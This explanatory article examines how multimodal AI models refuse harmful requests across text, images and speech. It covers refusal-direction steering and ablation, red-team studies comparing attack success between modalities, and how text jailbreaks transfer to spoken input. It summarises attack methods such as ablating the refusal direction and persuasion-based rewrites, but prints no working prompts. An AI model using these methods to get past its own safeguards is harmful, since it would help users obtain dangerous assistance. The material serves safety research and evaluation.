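# Dividing Safety Measures Between Text, Images and Audio in Multimodal AI Models

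## What does it mean to divide safety measures between modalities?

A multimodal AI model accepts text and images, and often video and speech. Researchers call each kind of input a modality. Developers train these models, mostly on written text, to refuse requests such as those for help with fraud or violence. Harmful images and videos are harder to collect than harmful sentences (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*), so a multimodal model typically inherits its refusals from the language model inside it. But a user can type a request, photograph it written on a page, or say it aloud. A developer therefore has to decide whether one set of safeguards is enough for text, images and speech or each modality needs its own, and how strong to make them.

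### One request, three routes

When a user types a request for help forging a medical prescription, the software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. These vectors enter the backbone, the language model that processes every input through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer adds something to the vector, computed from that position and the earlier ones, and passes the result on. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model that Google published in 2026, has 48 layers, and each of its activations has 3,840 numbers. Whether the model refuses the request or helps with the forgery depends on these activations.

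If the same words appear in an image, two more components process it before the backbone does. An encoder, which is a separate network, divides the image into small patches and computes vectors that summarise their content. A projector, often just one matrix multiplication, then converts those vectors into the format that the backbone uses. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the image encoder in the larger Gemma 4 models has 550 million parameters and produces at most 70 to 1,120 vectors per image, depending on the setting. Spoken words pass similarly through an audio encoder. After the projector, all the vectors form one sequence and pass through the same layers.

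A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because its encoder does not recover the words, or because the words arrive intact but do not trigger a refusal. To tell these failures apart, *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses harmful text typed in several languages, which mainly tests the backbone's comprehension, and the same text drawn into an image, which mainly tests the encoder's ability to read it.

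### Cascaded, adapted and native models

Some products use a cascaded system, in which a speech recogniser transcribes what the user said and a text model answers the transcript, so no audio encoder feeds the backbone. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, presents this design alongside models that take audio directly, and notes that a developer can run policy checks on the transcript before the text model responds. The design is attractive for safety because every safeguard built for typed text also covers speech. However, these safeguards cover only what the transcript records, which excludes tone of voice.

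Developers build an adapted model from a backbone, a language model already trained on text. They connect it to a separately trained encoder through a projector, then fine-tune some or all of the combined model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu et al., 2026) calls this late fusion. Without the output stage, the paper writes it as $\text{LLM}(\{P_i(E_i(m_i))\})$, where $m_i$ is the input in modality $i$, $E_i$ its encoder and $P_i$ its projector. The backbone has usually learned to refuse harmful requests before it processes any images.

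Natively multimodal models learn from several modalities early in training, so their visual and language representations develop together, as *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes. The term is sometimes used broadly. Google DeepMind applies it to the whole Gemma 4 family, although every model except the 12B uses encoders that stayed frozen during pre-training. The 12B model has no encoders. Instead, one matrix converts image patches of 48 by 48 pixels into backbone vectors, and another converts 40-millisecond slices of raw audio. An and colleagues also count encoder-based Gemma models as native, but they reserve the term "early fusion" for designs that map every modality into one shared space from the start.

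A multimodal model built without encoders can, in effect, develop them inside its backbone during training, so that its early layers process each modality largely separately. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in Gemma 4 12B, reported in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. They gave the model the same recordings alongside different texts and pictures and compared the audio activations layer by layer. The similarity stayed well above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1, up to layer 12 and then began to fall. The model also answered questions about image and sound together just as accurately when they encoded each modality in isolation through these early layers.

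*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech models that take audio directly with cascades built on the same backbones. Ultravox behaved almost like its cascade. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio diverged more from its cascade. When judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, the two had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.54, against 0.75 for Ultravox and its cascade. An architecture diagram is therefore a poor guide to whether spoken harm produces the same internal state as written harm, and researchers have to look at the activations to find out.

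### The refusal direction

Their main instrument comes from work on text models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations just after each instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

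Here $H$ is the harmful set, $B$ the harmless set, and $x(t)$ the activation for instruction $t$ at one layer and one token position. They computed a candidate for every layer and every position after the instruction, and chose the one that controlled refusal best on held-out examples as the refusal direction. D'Incà and colleagues also filter the examples, averaging only over harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered.

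In a two-dimensional example, suppose two harmless requests produce the activations (0, 1) and (2, 1), and two harmful ones produce (3, 5) and (5, 5). The averages are (1, 1) and (4, 5), and subtracting the first from the second gives $r$ = (3, 4). Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). An activation's score, which measures how far it lies along the refusal direction, is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4. Suppose the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 4. That cut-off is the refusal boundary, though it may be less sharp in a real model.

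Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Adding $r$ to the harmless activation (2, 1) gives (5, 5), which has a score of 7.0, so the toy model refuses. When Arditi and colleagues did this to real models, the models refused harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga.

Ablation removes the component instead:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

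Subtracting 6.4 times (0.6, 0.8) from the harmful average (4, 5) leaves (0.16, −0.12), which scores zero, so the toy model complies. Arditi and colleagues applied this operation at every layer and position in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, and it largely disabled refusal of harmful requests. Adding the direction tests whether it is enough to cause a refusal, and ablating it tests whether the model can refuse without it. However, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later found geometrically distinct directions across eleven categories of refusal in text models, though steering along any of them raised refusals in much the same way.

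Suppose that attaching an image to the toy model's input moves every activation by (−5, 0), whatever the image shows. This displacement, called a representation shift, lowers every score by 3, so the harmful request's score falls below the boundary. Steering can undo this by adding 3 along $\hat{r}$, but the table shows what happens if the developer also applies that correction to typed requests.

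| Request | Activation | Score | Response | Score after steering | Response after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, typed | (4, 5) | 6.4 | refuses | 9.4 | refuses |
| Harmless, typed | (2, 1) | 2.0 | answers | 5.0 | refuses |
| Harmful, with image | (−1, 5) | 3.4 | answers | 6.4 | refuses |
| Harmless, with image | (−3, 1) | −1.0 | answers | 2.0 | answers |

The second row shows over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. This is a persistent drawback of steering, and the rate can be very high. When D'Incà and colleagues steered a small Gemma 3 model during image captioning, the model rejected 96.4% of safe images with one choice of layer.

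### Classes of harmful input

The forged prescription example has so far taken three simple forms, but attackers have others. The differences matter because a safeguard that stops one class of attack may have nothing to detect in another. A plain request puts the harm in typed words, with or without an irrelevant picture. The same words can also be shown as text in an image or spoken in audio. A filter that recovers the words can treat all three forms alike.

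The harm in a photograph can lie in the object or scene it shows, which leaves no text to extract. In an optimised perturbation, the attacker computes small changes to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, that push the model towards compliance. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys several attacks of this kind, including one in which a single optimised image made a model comply with harmful requests in general. It also describes threats that arise only when the model combines inputs that each look benign alone. A split-intent input is a threat of this type because its harmful meaning appears only when text and image are read together, so a filter that inspects them separately will pass both.

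A jailbreak is an input built to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A plain request is not a jailbreak, but it provides the baseline. For a fair comparison, the request has to stay the same while its form changes. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle by converting 972 harmful requests into 24 forms each, from plain text to video with noisy speech, to make a test set of 23,328 items.

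Researchers usually measure safety by attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harfully, though some use an average harmfulness score instead. The result depends heavily on who or what does the scoring. Arditi and colleagues used one score that looked for stock phrases of apology and another from a classifier that looked for harmful content, because a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing dangerous. Pan and colleagues address a problem specific to multimodal tests. A model that cannot make out a noisy recording will not answer it harmfully, but this doesn't show that the model is safe. They therefore first ask the model to describe the input, and count attack success only over the cases where the description matches the original request.

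Judge errors can also make modalities appear to differ when they don't. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that two systems with the same true rate of compliance get different scores if the judge errs at different rates on their answers. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests whether they come as text or as images, and the judge catches 90% of those cases. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of the remaining answers to text requests and 15% of those to image requests, the measured attack success is 22% for text and 30% for images. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports false positives separately for this reason.

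### What there is to divide

Training data are the most expensive of the safety measures. With a fixed budget, a developer can buy many harmful sentences paired with correct refusals, or fewer images and recordings. Steering strength costs almost nothing to vary, and in the toy example it should be 3 for inputs with an image and zero for typed ones. The developer can get the same result by leaving the activations unchanged and lowering the refusal threshold from 4 to 1 whenever an image is present. The model then refuses the harmful image request (3.4) and answers the harmless one (−1.0).

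Using the same detection threshold and steering strength for all modalities does not guarantee equal protection. In *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that scores each input from the model's activations and starts steering when the score reaches 0.5. They used that threshold and the same steering strength throughout. In Chameleon, an early-fusion model, attack success over 500 test inputs of each type fell from 51.6% to 18.8% when the toxic content was in the text, but only from 52.0% to 43.7% when it was in the image. In LLaVA-OV, an encoder-based model, attack success with toxic images fell from 70.6% to zero. Wu and colleagues suggest that Chameleon's activations barely distinguish toxic images from safe ones. If so, a separate threshold for images would not have helped much.

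Input filters work outside the model and classify a request before the model answers. A developer can run a separate filter for each modality or one filter for all of them. *OmniGuard* (2025) presents a single filter for text, images, video and audio, and examines whether what it learns about harm in some modalities carries over to modalities missing from its training. A single filter can also look for harmful combinations of modalities. The instructions in *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for such filters, call for identifying both the risks within each modality and those that arise between modalities.

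Of the things divided between modalities, testing effort is the easiest to overlook. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 reports minimal policy violations for text-to-text and image-to-text use, though three of the five models also accept audio.

### Two hypotheses

How to divide safety measures between modalities depends on how the backbone represents the request for a forged prescription when it is typed, pictured or spoken. One hypothesis is that the encoders and early layers strip away the form of the input, so that by the middle layers all three versions lie at about the same distance along the same refusal direction. One correction, computed from cheap text data, could then serve every modality, and paying for harmful recordings would add little. The other hypothesis is that the model represents harm separately for each kind of input. A correction derived from text would then have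 no useful effect on images and speech, or would shift their representations in an unhelpful direction, and each modality would need its own data, direction and strength.

Ablation can distinguish between the hypotheses. Researchers can remove the refusal direction found using text, then show the model a harmful photograph that it previously refused. The model should stop refusing if harmful text and images converge on a shared representation, but should still refuse if images trigger refusal through a separate mechanism.

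Convergence may also be partial. It may hold for spoken words, which can be transcribed, but not for photographs. It may hold only in late layers, which would limit where a defence can act. Text and images may also share a direction but have different boundaries. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests this pattern, which is also built into the toy example above. A developer could then take the direction from text but would have to measure the boundary separately for each modality.

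## Do deployed models refuse less often when a request includes an image or speech?

Outsiders usually cannot inspect a commercial model's activations, but they can send it the same harmful request with and without an image and compare the answers. In two studies from Appen, a company that supplies training data and human ratings to AI developers, some models refused less often with an image and others refused more often. If images slipped past safeguards learned from text, all the models should have refused less often. Neither study covered speech. OpenAI publishes safety scores for its voice models, but not scores for the same requests typed as text.

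### Two generations of models

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested eight models, all now old, on the same 726 prompts. Twenty-six professional red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote the prompts in 363 pairs, each with a text-only version and one with an image. The prompts were requests for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour, and both versions in a pair used the same strategy, such as role play. The first phase covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus. The second covered their successors: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni.

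In 211 of the 363 image versions, the harmful request stays in typed text and the picture beside it is harmless. Another 89 show the request as text inside an image, and 63 combine a harmful picture with a harmless or ambiguous caption. The study therefore mainly measures whether the presence of a picture changes how a model responds to harmful typed requests.

Raters scored every answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had produced it. Seventeen raters in the first phase and 12 in the second gave a total of 82,256 ratings. Attack success is essentially the share of ratings above 1, so even a "mildly harmful" answer counts as a success. For each 1, raters also recorded whether the model had declined outright or had engaged with the prompt harmlessly.

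Across all eight models, attack success averaged 35% for typed prompts and 31% for prompts with an image. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), Van Doren and Ford had already concluded from the first phase that multimodal inputs are not necessarily riskier than text. But the models differed widely, most clearly in their refusals.

### Working out each model's refusal gap

Ford and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the outright refusals, to separate the effect of modality from differences between prompts and between raters. In simplified form it is

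$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_m + (\gamma + \delta_m)\,T + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the probability that model $m$ refuses outright, so the left-hand side is the log-odds of refusal. $T$ is 1 for a typed prompt and 0 for a prompt with an image. The omitted terms cover the attack strategy, the category of harm, how the image version was made, and adjustments for each prompt and rater. $\beta_m$ and $\delta_m$ are zero for the model used as the reference. Every other model's gap between typed prompts and prompts with images is $\gamma + \delta_m$.

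GPT-4o is the reference model, the only one of the eight without its own coefficient. The text-only coefficient, $\gamma$, is −2.03. Since $e^{-2.03}$ is about 0.13, GPT-4o's odds of refusing a typed prompt were roughly an eighth of its odds of refusing a prompt with an image.

For the other models, the interaction term $\delta_m$ has to be added:

- GPT-5: −2.03 + 2.87 = +0.84
- Claude Sonnet 3.5: −2.03 + 2.06 = +0.03
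- Claude Sonnet 4.5: −2.03 + 0.94 = −1.09

Whether a model refuses less often when a request includes an image depends on the model. GPT-5 refused typed prompts more readily than prompts with images, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 treated the two almost alike. The paper wrongly describes −2.03 as an overall effect, and takes the positive interactions to mean that typed prompts raised refusals in most models, including Pixtral 12B. But adding Pixtral 12B's interaction of +1.25 to −2.03 gives −0.78, so it also refused typed prompts less readily.

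The table shows the results for all eight models. The refusal percentages are regression estimates for a typical prompt and rater, so they differ from the raw shares.

| Model | Log-odds gap (typed minus image) | Refusals, with image | Refusals, typed | Attack success, with image | Attack success, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.03 | 83.4% | 39.7% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | +0.84 | 0.04% | 0.1% | 27% | 26% |
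| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | +0.03 | 3.0% | 3.1% | 5% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.09 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 19% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B | −0.78 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 61% | 63% |
| Pixtral Large | −1.52 | 0.3% | 0.06% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus | +1.06 | 9.2% | 22.6% | 47% | 31% |
| Qwen Omni | +0.71 | 18.9% | 32.1% | 35% | 33% |

The table differs from the paper's text in two places. The text gives 0.3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5's refusals with images, but the log-odds beside that figure, −3.49, convert to 3.0%. The text's discussion of the first phase also gives a much lower attack success rate for GPT-4o than the appendix. The table uses the appendix figure, which agrees with the counts of ratings.

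Only GPT-4o and the two Qwen models have gaps that a user would notice. GPT-5's gap looks substantial in log-odds, but raters recorded an outright refusal in just 33 of the 8,712 ratings of its answers. Each answer received 12 ratings, so those 33 could have come from as few as three answers.

The outright refusal rate is also of little use for judging the safety of newer models. For GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus, the version the model refused more often was also the less harmful one. Claude Sonnet 3.5 refused both versions equally often, but attack success was more than twice as high for typed prompts. GPT-5 almost never refused outright, but 73% of its ratings were for answers that engaged with the prompt harmlessly. Ford and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low harm scores to high refusal rates, but their own counts do not support this. Raters recorded outright refusals in 12.9% of ratings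 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 62.8% for GPT-4o.

Another weakness of the regression is that it estimates only one modality gap per model for all three kinds of image version. If harmless pictures had no effect on a model's refusals but harmful photographs made it refuse less often, the coefficient would combine the two results.

### The same prompts in Spanish

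Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, used the same 363 scenarios and the four newer models, and added Mexican Spanish as a second language. Two native speakers translated the prompts and another checked the translations. Each model received each scenario in four forms: typed and with an image, in English and in Spanish. Nine native speakers per language rated the answers, giving 52,272 harm ratings. The table shows attack success, again the share of ratings above 1.

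| Model | English, with image | English, typed | Spanish, with image | Spanish, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.9% | 11.6% | 10.5% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 18.6% | 17.7% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Pixtral Large | 45.5% | 55.4% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.9% | 30.5% | 34.8% | 36.4% |
| All four | 26.7% | 28.8% | 22.6% | 23.1% |

In English, the statistical analysis found a credible difference between modalities only for Pixtral Large, which was more vulnerable to typed prompts. In Spanish, it found one for all four models, though the raw gaps were below three percentage points. Attacks on Qwen Omni succeeded slightly more often with images than with typed prompts in English, but slightly less often in Spanish.

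Language affected attack success more than modality did. The success rate of attacks on Pixtral Large fell from 50.5% in English to 32.0% in Spanish, while Qwen Omni's rose from 31.2% to 35.6%, making it the most vulnerable of the four models in Spanish. A developer who set image safeguards based on a modality gap measured in English could therefore get them wrong for Spanish speakers.

Ford and colleagues report that verbal tactics such as role play are less effective in Spanish than in English (odds ratio 0.45 for role play), while harmful images are more effective (odds ratio 1.58). They conclude from this difference that verbal and visual safety failures must arise through distinct mechanisms, which would favour the hypothesis that models represent harm separately for each modality.

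These ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because each compares one kind of attack with another. Role play's advantage over prompts with added noise was 1.165 in log-odds in English and 0.375 in Spanish, a difference of −0.79, which corresponds to a ratio of $e^{-0.79}$, or 0.45. So role play became less effective relative to noise, but it may not have become less effective overall. Harmful images are compared with text shown inside an image. They may have become more effective relative to that baseline without becoming more effective in absolute terms, and attack success across all prompts with images fell in Spanish. Translation may also have made some of the verbal tactics less persuasive. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that tests through a programming interface cannot tie differences in behaviour to particular mechanisms.

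Attack success in the two studies also depends heavily on the raters. GPT-5's rate in English is 27% in the longitudinal study and 18% in the bilingual one, which kept nine of the 12 English-speaking raters to match the Spanish panel's ages and genders. If both studies used the same answers, as the matching numbers of prompts and raters suggest, the three omitted raters must have judged about half of GPT-5's answers at least mildly harmful. Attack success rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5 with all 12 raters but hardly changed with nine.

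The modality gap varies less between panels because the same people rate both versions. With either panel, the gap is about one percentage point for GPT-5 and about ten for Pixtral Large.

### Results that developers publish

Google DeepMind runs separate automated safety tests on typed and image inputs, but its model cards report the results only as changes from an earlier model. The model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that policy violations fell by 0.4 percentage points for text and did not change for images, compared with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The card for that earlier model, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, reports a rise of 1.17 points for text and no change for images. Neither result shows whether the model is safer with text or with images, because an unchanged image score could mean violations in 1% of tests or in 20%. Gemini 3.8 Flash also accepts audio and video, but its card has no row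 of safety results for either.

Changes this small are typical of the larger models too. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, violations rise by 0.10 points for text and fall by 0.33 for images. The exception is the company's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, where violations fall by 1.18 points for text and 21.7 for images, compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If these are percentage points, as in the other cards, the older model must have violated policy in at least 21.7% of the image tests. Google had evidently found much more to fix in images than in text, although it remains unknown how often the older model violated policy in the text tests.

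OpenAI tests its models on disallowed requests that combine text and images. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra generally did better on these tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, apart from a statistically insignificant decline on hateful content. The tests measure safe completion, the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow, which avoids the problem with counting outright refusals. But the card's main tests of everyday conversations use different prompts, drawn from difficult cases in real use, so comparing the two sets of scores would not isolate the effect of an image.

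For speech, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes tests on recordings from users who had agreed to share them. On requests involving illicit behaviour, OpenAI gives GPT-Live-1 a safety score of 0.97, compared with 0.74 for the older voice model. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and the older model 0.88, but the difference is not statistically significant. OpenAI built these tests around cases that the older voice models had handled badly, so any new model was likely to show some improvement.

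In a second set of voice tests, OpenAI generated written prompts from its safety policies and converted them to speech. The card compares the new voice models only with the old ones. Giving the original text to the same model, or to a text model of similar ability, would have measured the effect of speech directly.

### Why a gap in refusals does not reveal its cause

Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 typed requests for help with forging a prescription, but only 60 when the same words appear in an image. The encoder may have failed to recover the words in 25 of the images. If the model refused 80% of the 75 requests it could read, it would refuse 60 in total, and its safeguards would be working as they do for text. Steering it harder towards refusal would then do little about the 25 images it could not read, and would make it refuse more harmless images. Pan and colleagues' check, which asks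 the model to describe the input first, can detect this kind of failure.

Another possibility is that the model reads everything, but the image version expresses harmful intent less clearly. A photograph of a prescription with a question about its layout could come from a pharmacist, and answering might be right. Appen's pairs may have this problem because the typed version has to name or describe what the picture shows, which can make the harm more explicit. This could explain some of the Qwen models' extra refusals of typed prompts. To rule this out, researchers have to confirm that both versions express the same intent before comparing refusal rates, as they did in one experiment on paired text and images.

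The safety mechanism itself may also fail. The model recovers the words and the intent, but the image shifts the model's activations across the refusal boundary, as in the toy example. An image-specific correction addresses that fault directly.

Higher refusal rates are just as ambiguous. GPT-4o's frequent refusals of prompts with images could come from the model or from a separate moderation filter that OpenAI runs around it, and the answers alone don't show which. Even equal refusal rates for typed requests and requests with images don't establish that the same mechanism handles both. A model that fails to recognize some harmful images, but refuses unusually often when it does recognize them, could match its typed refusal rate by coincidence. To separate these causes, researchers need to vary the image and the type of query independently, or intervene on the model's activations and see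 whether the refusals change.

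## Does a jailbreak that works in text also work when spoken?

Text jailbreaks often work when spoken, though most lose some of their effect when a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same jailbreaks typed and spoken, a kind of paired comparison missing from OpenAI's published voice tests. Chen, Yu and colleagues also proved that if the two versions produce similar enough activations, the model's answers must be similar too. The "curse" is that training a model to understand speech as well as it understands text can also expose it to spoken versions of text jailbreaks. But the same theorem suggests that a defence built for text could protect speech.

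### Typed attacks read aloud

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni (3B and 7B), Qwen3-Omni, InteractiveOmni and a June 2025 version of GPT-4o-audio, none of which is a leading model today. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 misuse behaviours in ten categories. Three automated attacks rewrote each request as a text jailbreak. PAP wraps the request in persuasive arguments, AutoDAN-Turbo searches for strategies that work and stores them for reuse, and ReNeLLM nests the request inside another task, such as completing code. The models received the resulting prompts first as text and then as synthesised speech.

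For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran four attacks designed for audio. SSJ and the Dialogue Attack combine audio with typed text. VoiceJailbreak uses a spoken fictional story, and Speech Editing changes how a plain request sounds, such as its speed or accent.

An automated judge called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it fulfilled the harmful request. The table shows the average over the five models.

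| Attack | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| PAP | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| SSJ (audio with text) | – | 0.62 |
| Dialogue Attack (audio with text) | – | 0.62 |
| VoiceJailbreak | – | 0.24 |
| Speech Editing | – | 0.23 |

Counting refusals would have hidden most of these differences. Spoken ReNeLLM prompts avoided a recognisable refusal 94% of the time, but the responses had an average harmfulness of only 0.45, so many of them must have been vague or irrelevant.

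Chen and colleagues conclude that spoken text attacks match or beat attacks designed for audio. That is clearly true of PAP, which was the most harmful audio attack on four of the five models, but less true of AutoDAN-Turbo, which came just behind SSJ and the Dialogue Attack on average. ReNeLLM was well behind those two. PAP could use up to 25 rewrites of each request, while Speech Editing had ten variants and VoiceJailbreak had three, so some of PAP's lead may come from its extra attempts.

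Many voice assistants accept only speech, which would prevent an attacker from refining prompts by typing them. To simulate this, Chen and colleagues took prompts that had scored at least 0.75 on Qwen3-Omni and tried them on the other four models. The PAP prompts averaged 0.71 when read aloud and 0.83 when typed, compared with 0.58 and 0.62 for AutoDAN-Turbo and 0.48 and 0.73 for ReNeLLM. VoiceJailbreak averaged 0.27 and Speech Editing 0.21, even though both attacked the four models directly.

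The comparison favours the transferred prompts because they had already worked on one model, whereas the VoiceJailbreak and Speech Editing scores cover all 100 requests. But this can't explain the whole difference, because Chen and colleagues had more than 70 successful prompts to transfer. Even if every discarded request had scored zero, spoken PAP would still have averaged about 0.50.

### Mixed results on other models

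*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 246 harmful requests to run a similar comparison on 12 older audio models. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. Two of the four text attacks succeeded more often when spoken, and the other two succeeded less often.

| Attack | Attack success, typed | Attack success, spoken |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 17.0% | 21.5% |
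| Persuasion (PAP) | 86.3% | 90.4% |
| Nested fiction | 36.8% | 21.8% |
| Ready-made jailbreak template | 33.2% | 22.8% |
| Harmful examples placed before the request | 15.6% | 42.3% |

PAP's success rates are close to the maximum in both modalities, partly because an attack counted as successful if any of 40 rewrites worked. The averages also hide large differences between models. The ready-made template succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash 12.2% of the time when typed and 72.4% when spoken. Against SALMONN, an open model, its success rate fell from 83.3% when typed to 8.5% when spoken. Peng and colleagues attribute similar drops in two other models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, to their poor understanding of audio.

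In an earlier study, *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that ChatGPT's then-new voice mode largely resisted text jailbreaks read aloud, so they designed VoiceJailbreak, which raised average attack success from 0.033 to 0.778. Chen and colleagues tested a later version of GPT-4o, on which VoiceJailbreak scored only 0.06 and the three spoken text attacks scored between 0.62 and 0.74. The scoring methods differ, but the reversal is large enough to suggest that results for a particular attack soon go out of date.

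A text jailbreak's success in speech seems to depend partly on how well its wording survives being read aloud. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) reports that existing text jailbreaks transfer poorly to speech-driven systems, and that strings produced by optimisation become unintelligible when spoken. PAP prompts are ordinary prose and lose little. ReNeLLM relies on punctuation and layout, which a speech synthesiser may skip or describe in words. ReNeLLM's harmfulness fell much less on Qwen3-Omni (from 0.88 to 0.74) and GPT-4o-audio (from 0.80 to 0.69) than on the other three models. Chen and colleagues suggest that these two models understand audio well enough to recover more of the original meaning. If so, more text attacks would transfer to models that understand speech better.

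### Why similar activations limit the gap

The theorem in *The Alignment Curse* makes this idea precise. Take a set of text jailbreaks and their spoken versions, and record the activation $z$ that each prompt produces at some layer. The typed prompts give one distribution of activations, $P_{\text{text}}$, and the spoken prompts give another, $P_{\text{speech}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

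$$\text{KL}(P_{\text{speech}} \,\|\, P_{\text{text}}) = \sum_z P_{\text{speech}}(z)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{speech}}(z)}{P_{\text{text}}(z)}$$

The ratio divides an activation's probability under speech by its probability under text, and the sum averages the logarithm of that ratio over the spoken prompts. For continuous activations, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It is infinite if speech produces activations that text never produces.

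For example, suppose we divide all possible activations into two regions, A and B. If 90% of typed prompts land in A and 10% in B, while spoken prompts split evenly, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

Now let $f(z)$ be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer when its activation is $z$. The gap between speech and text in the overall probability of a harmful answer is

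$$\sum_z f(z)\,\big[P_{\text{speech}}(z) - P_{\text{text}}(z)\big]$$

Since $f(z)$ is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest if the model always answers harmfully at activations that are more likely under speech and never at the others. In the example, the model would always answer harmfully in B and never in A, which gives a gap of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. This maximum is called the total variation distance between the two distributions. Swapping speech and text gives the same limit, so the gap cannot exceed it in either direction.

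The last step uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, which states that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. In the example, the square root of 0.51/2 is about 0.51, which is indeed above 0.4. So if the divergence is at most δ,

$$\big|\Pr(\text{harmful} \mid \text{speech}) - \Pr(\text{harmful} \mid \text{text})\big| \le \sqrt{\delta/2}$$

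At δ = 2 the right-hand side equals 1. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out when δ is 2 or more. The same argument applies to StrongREJECT scores, which also lie between 0 and 1.

The proof assumes that the activation $z$ contains everything about the input that affects the answer, so if two inputs produce the same $z$, the model must respond to them the same way, whether they arrived as text or speech.

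### Checking the bound on two models

Chen and colleagues could not measure the true divergence directly, so they estimated it. They compressed the activations to 15 dimensions and trained a simple classifier to tell spoken prompts from typed ones. If the classifier assigns probability $s$ to an activation being from speech, then $s/(1-s)$ estimates the ratio in the KL formula. They estimated δ by averaging the logarithm of this ratio over spoken prompts that were not in the classifier's training data.

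They published final-layer estimates for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and InteractiveOmni. The table compares the gap that each estimate allows with the gap in harmfulness scores.

| Model and attack | Estimated δ | Largest gap allowed | Typed score | Spoken score | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
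| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM | 3.33 | any | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni, PAP | 3.40 | any | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| InteractiveOmni, AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | any | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| InteractiveOmni, ReNeLLM | 3.37 | any | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

All six results are consistent with the theorem, but only the first two could have contradicted it. PAP on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is the strictest test, and its result is only narrowly consistent with the theorem. The two models also differ as expected. InteractiveOmni represents typed and spoken jailbreaks very differently, and attacks on it lose at least half their harmfulness when spoken.

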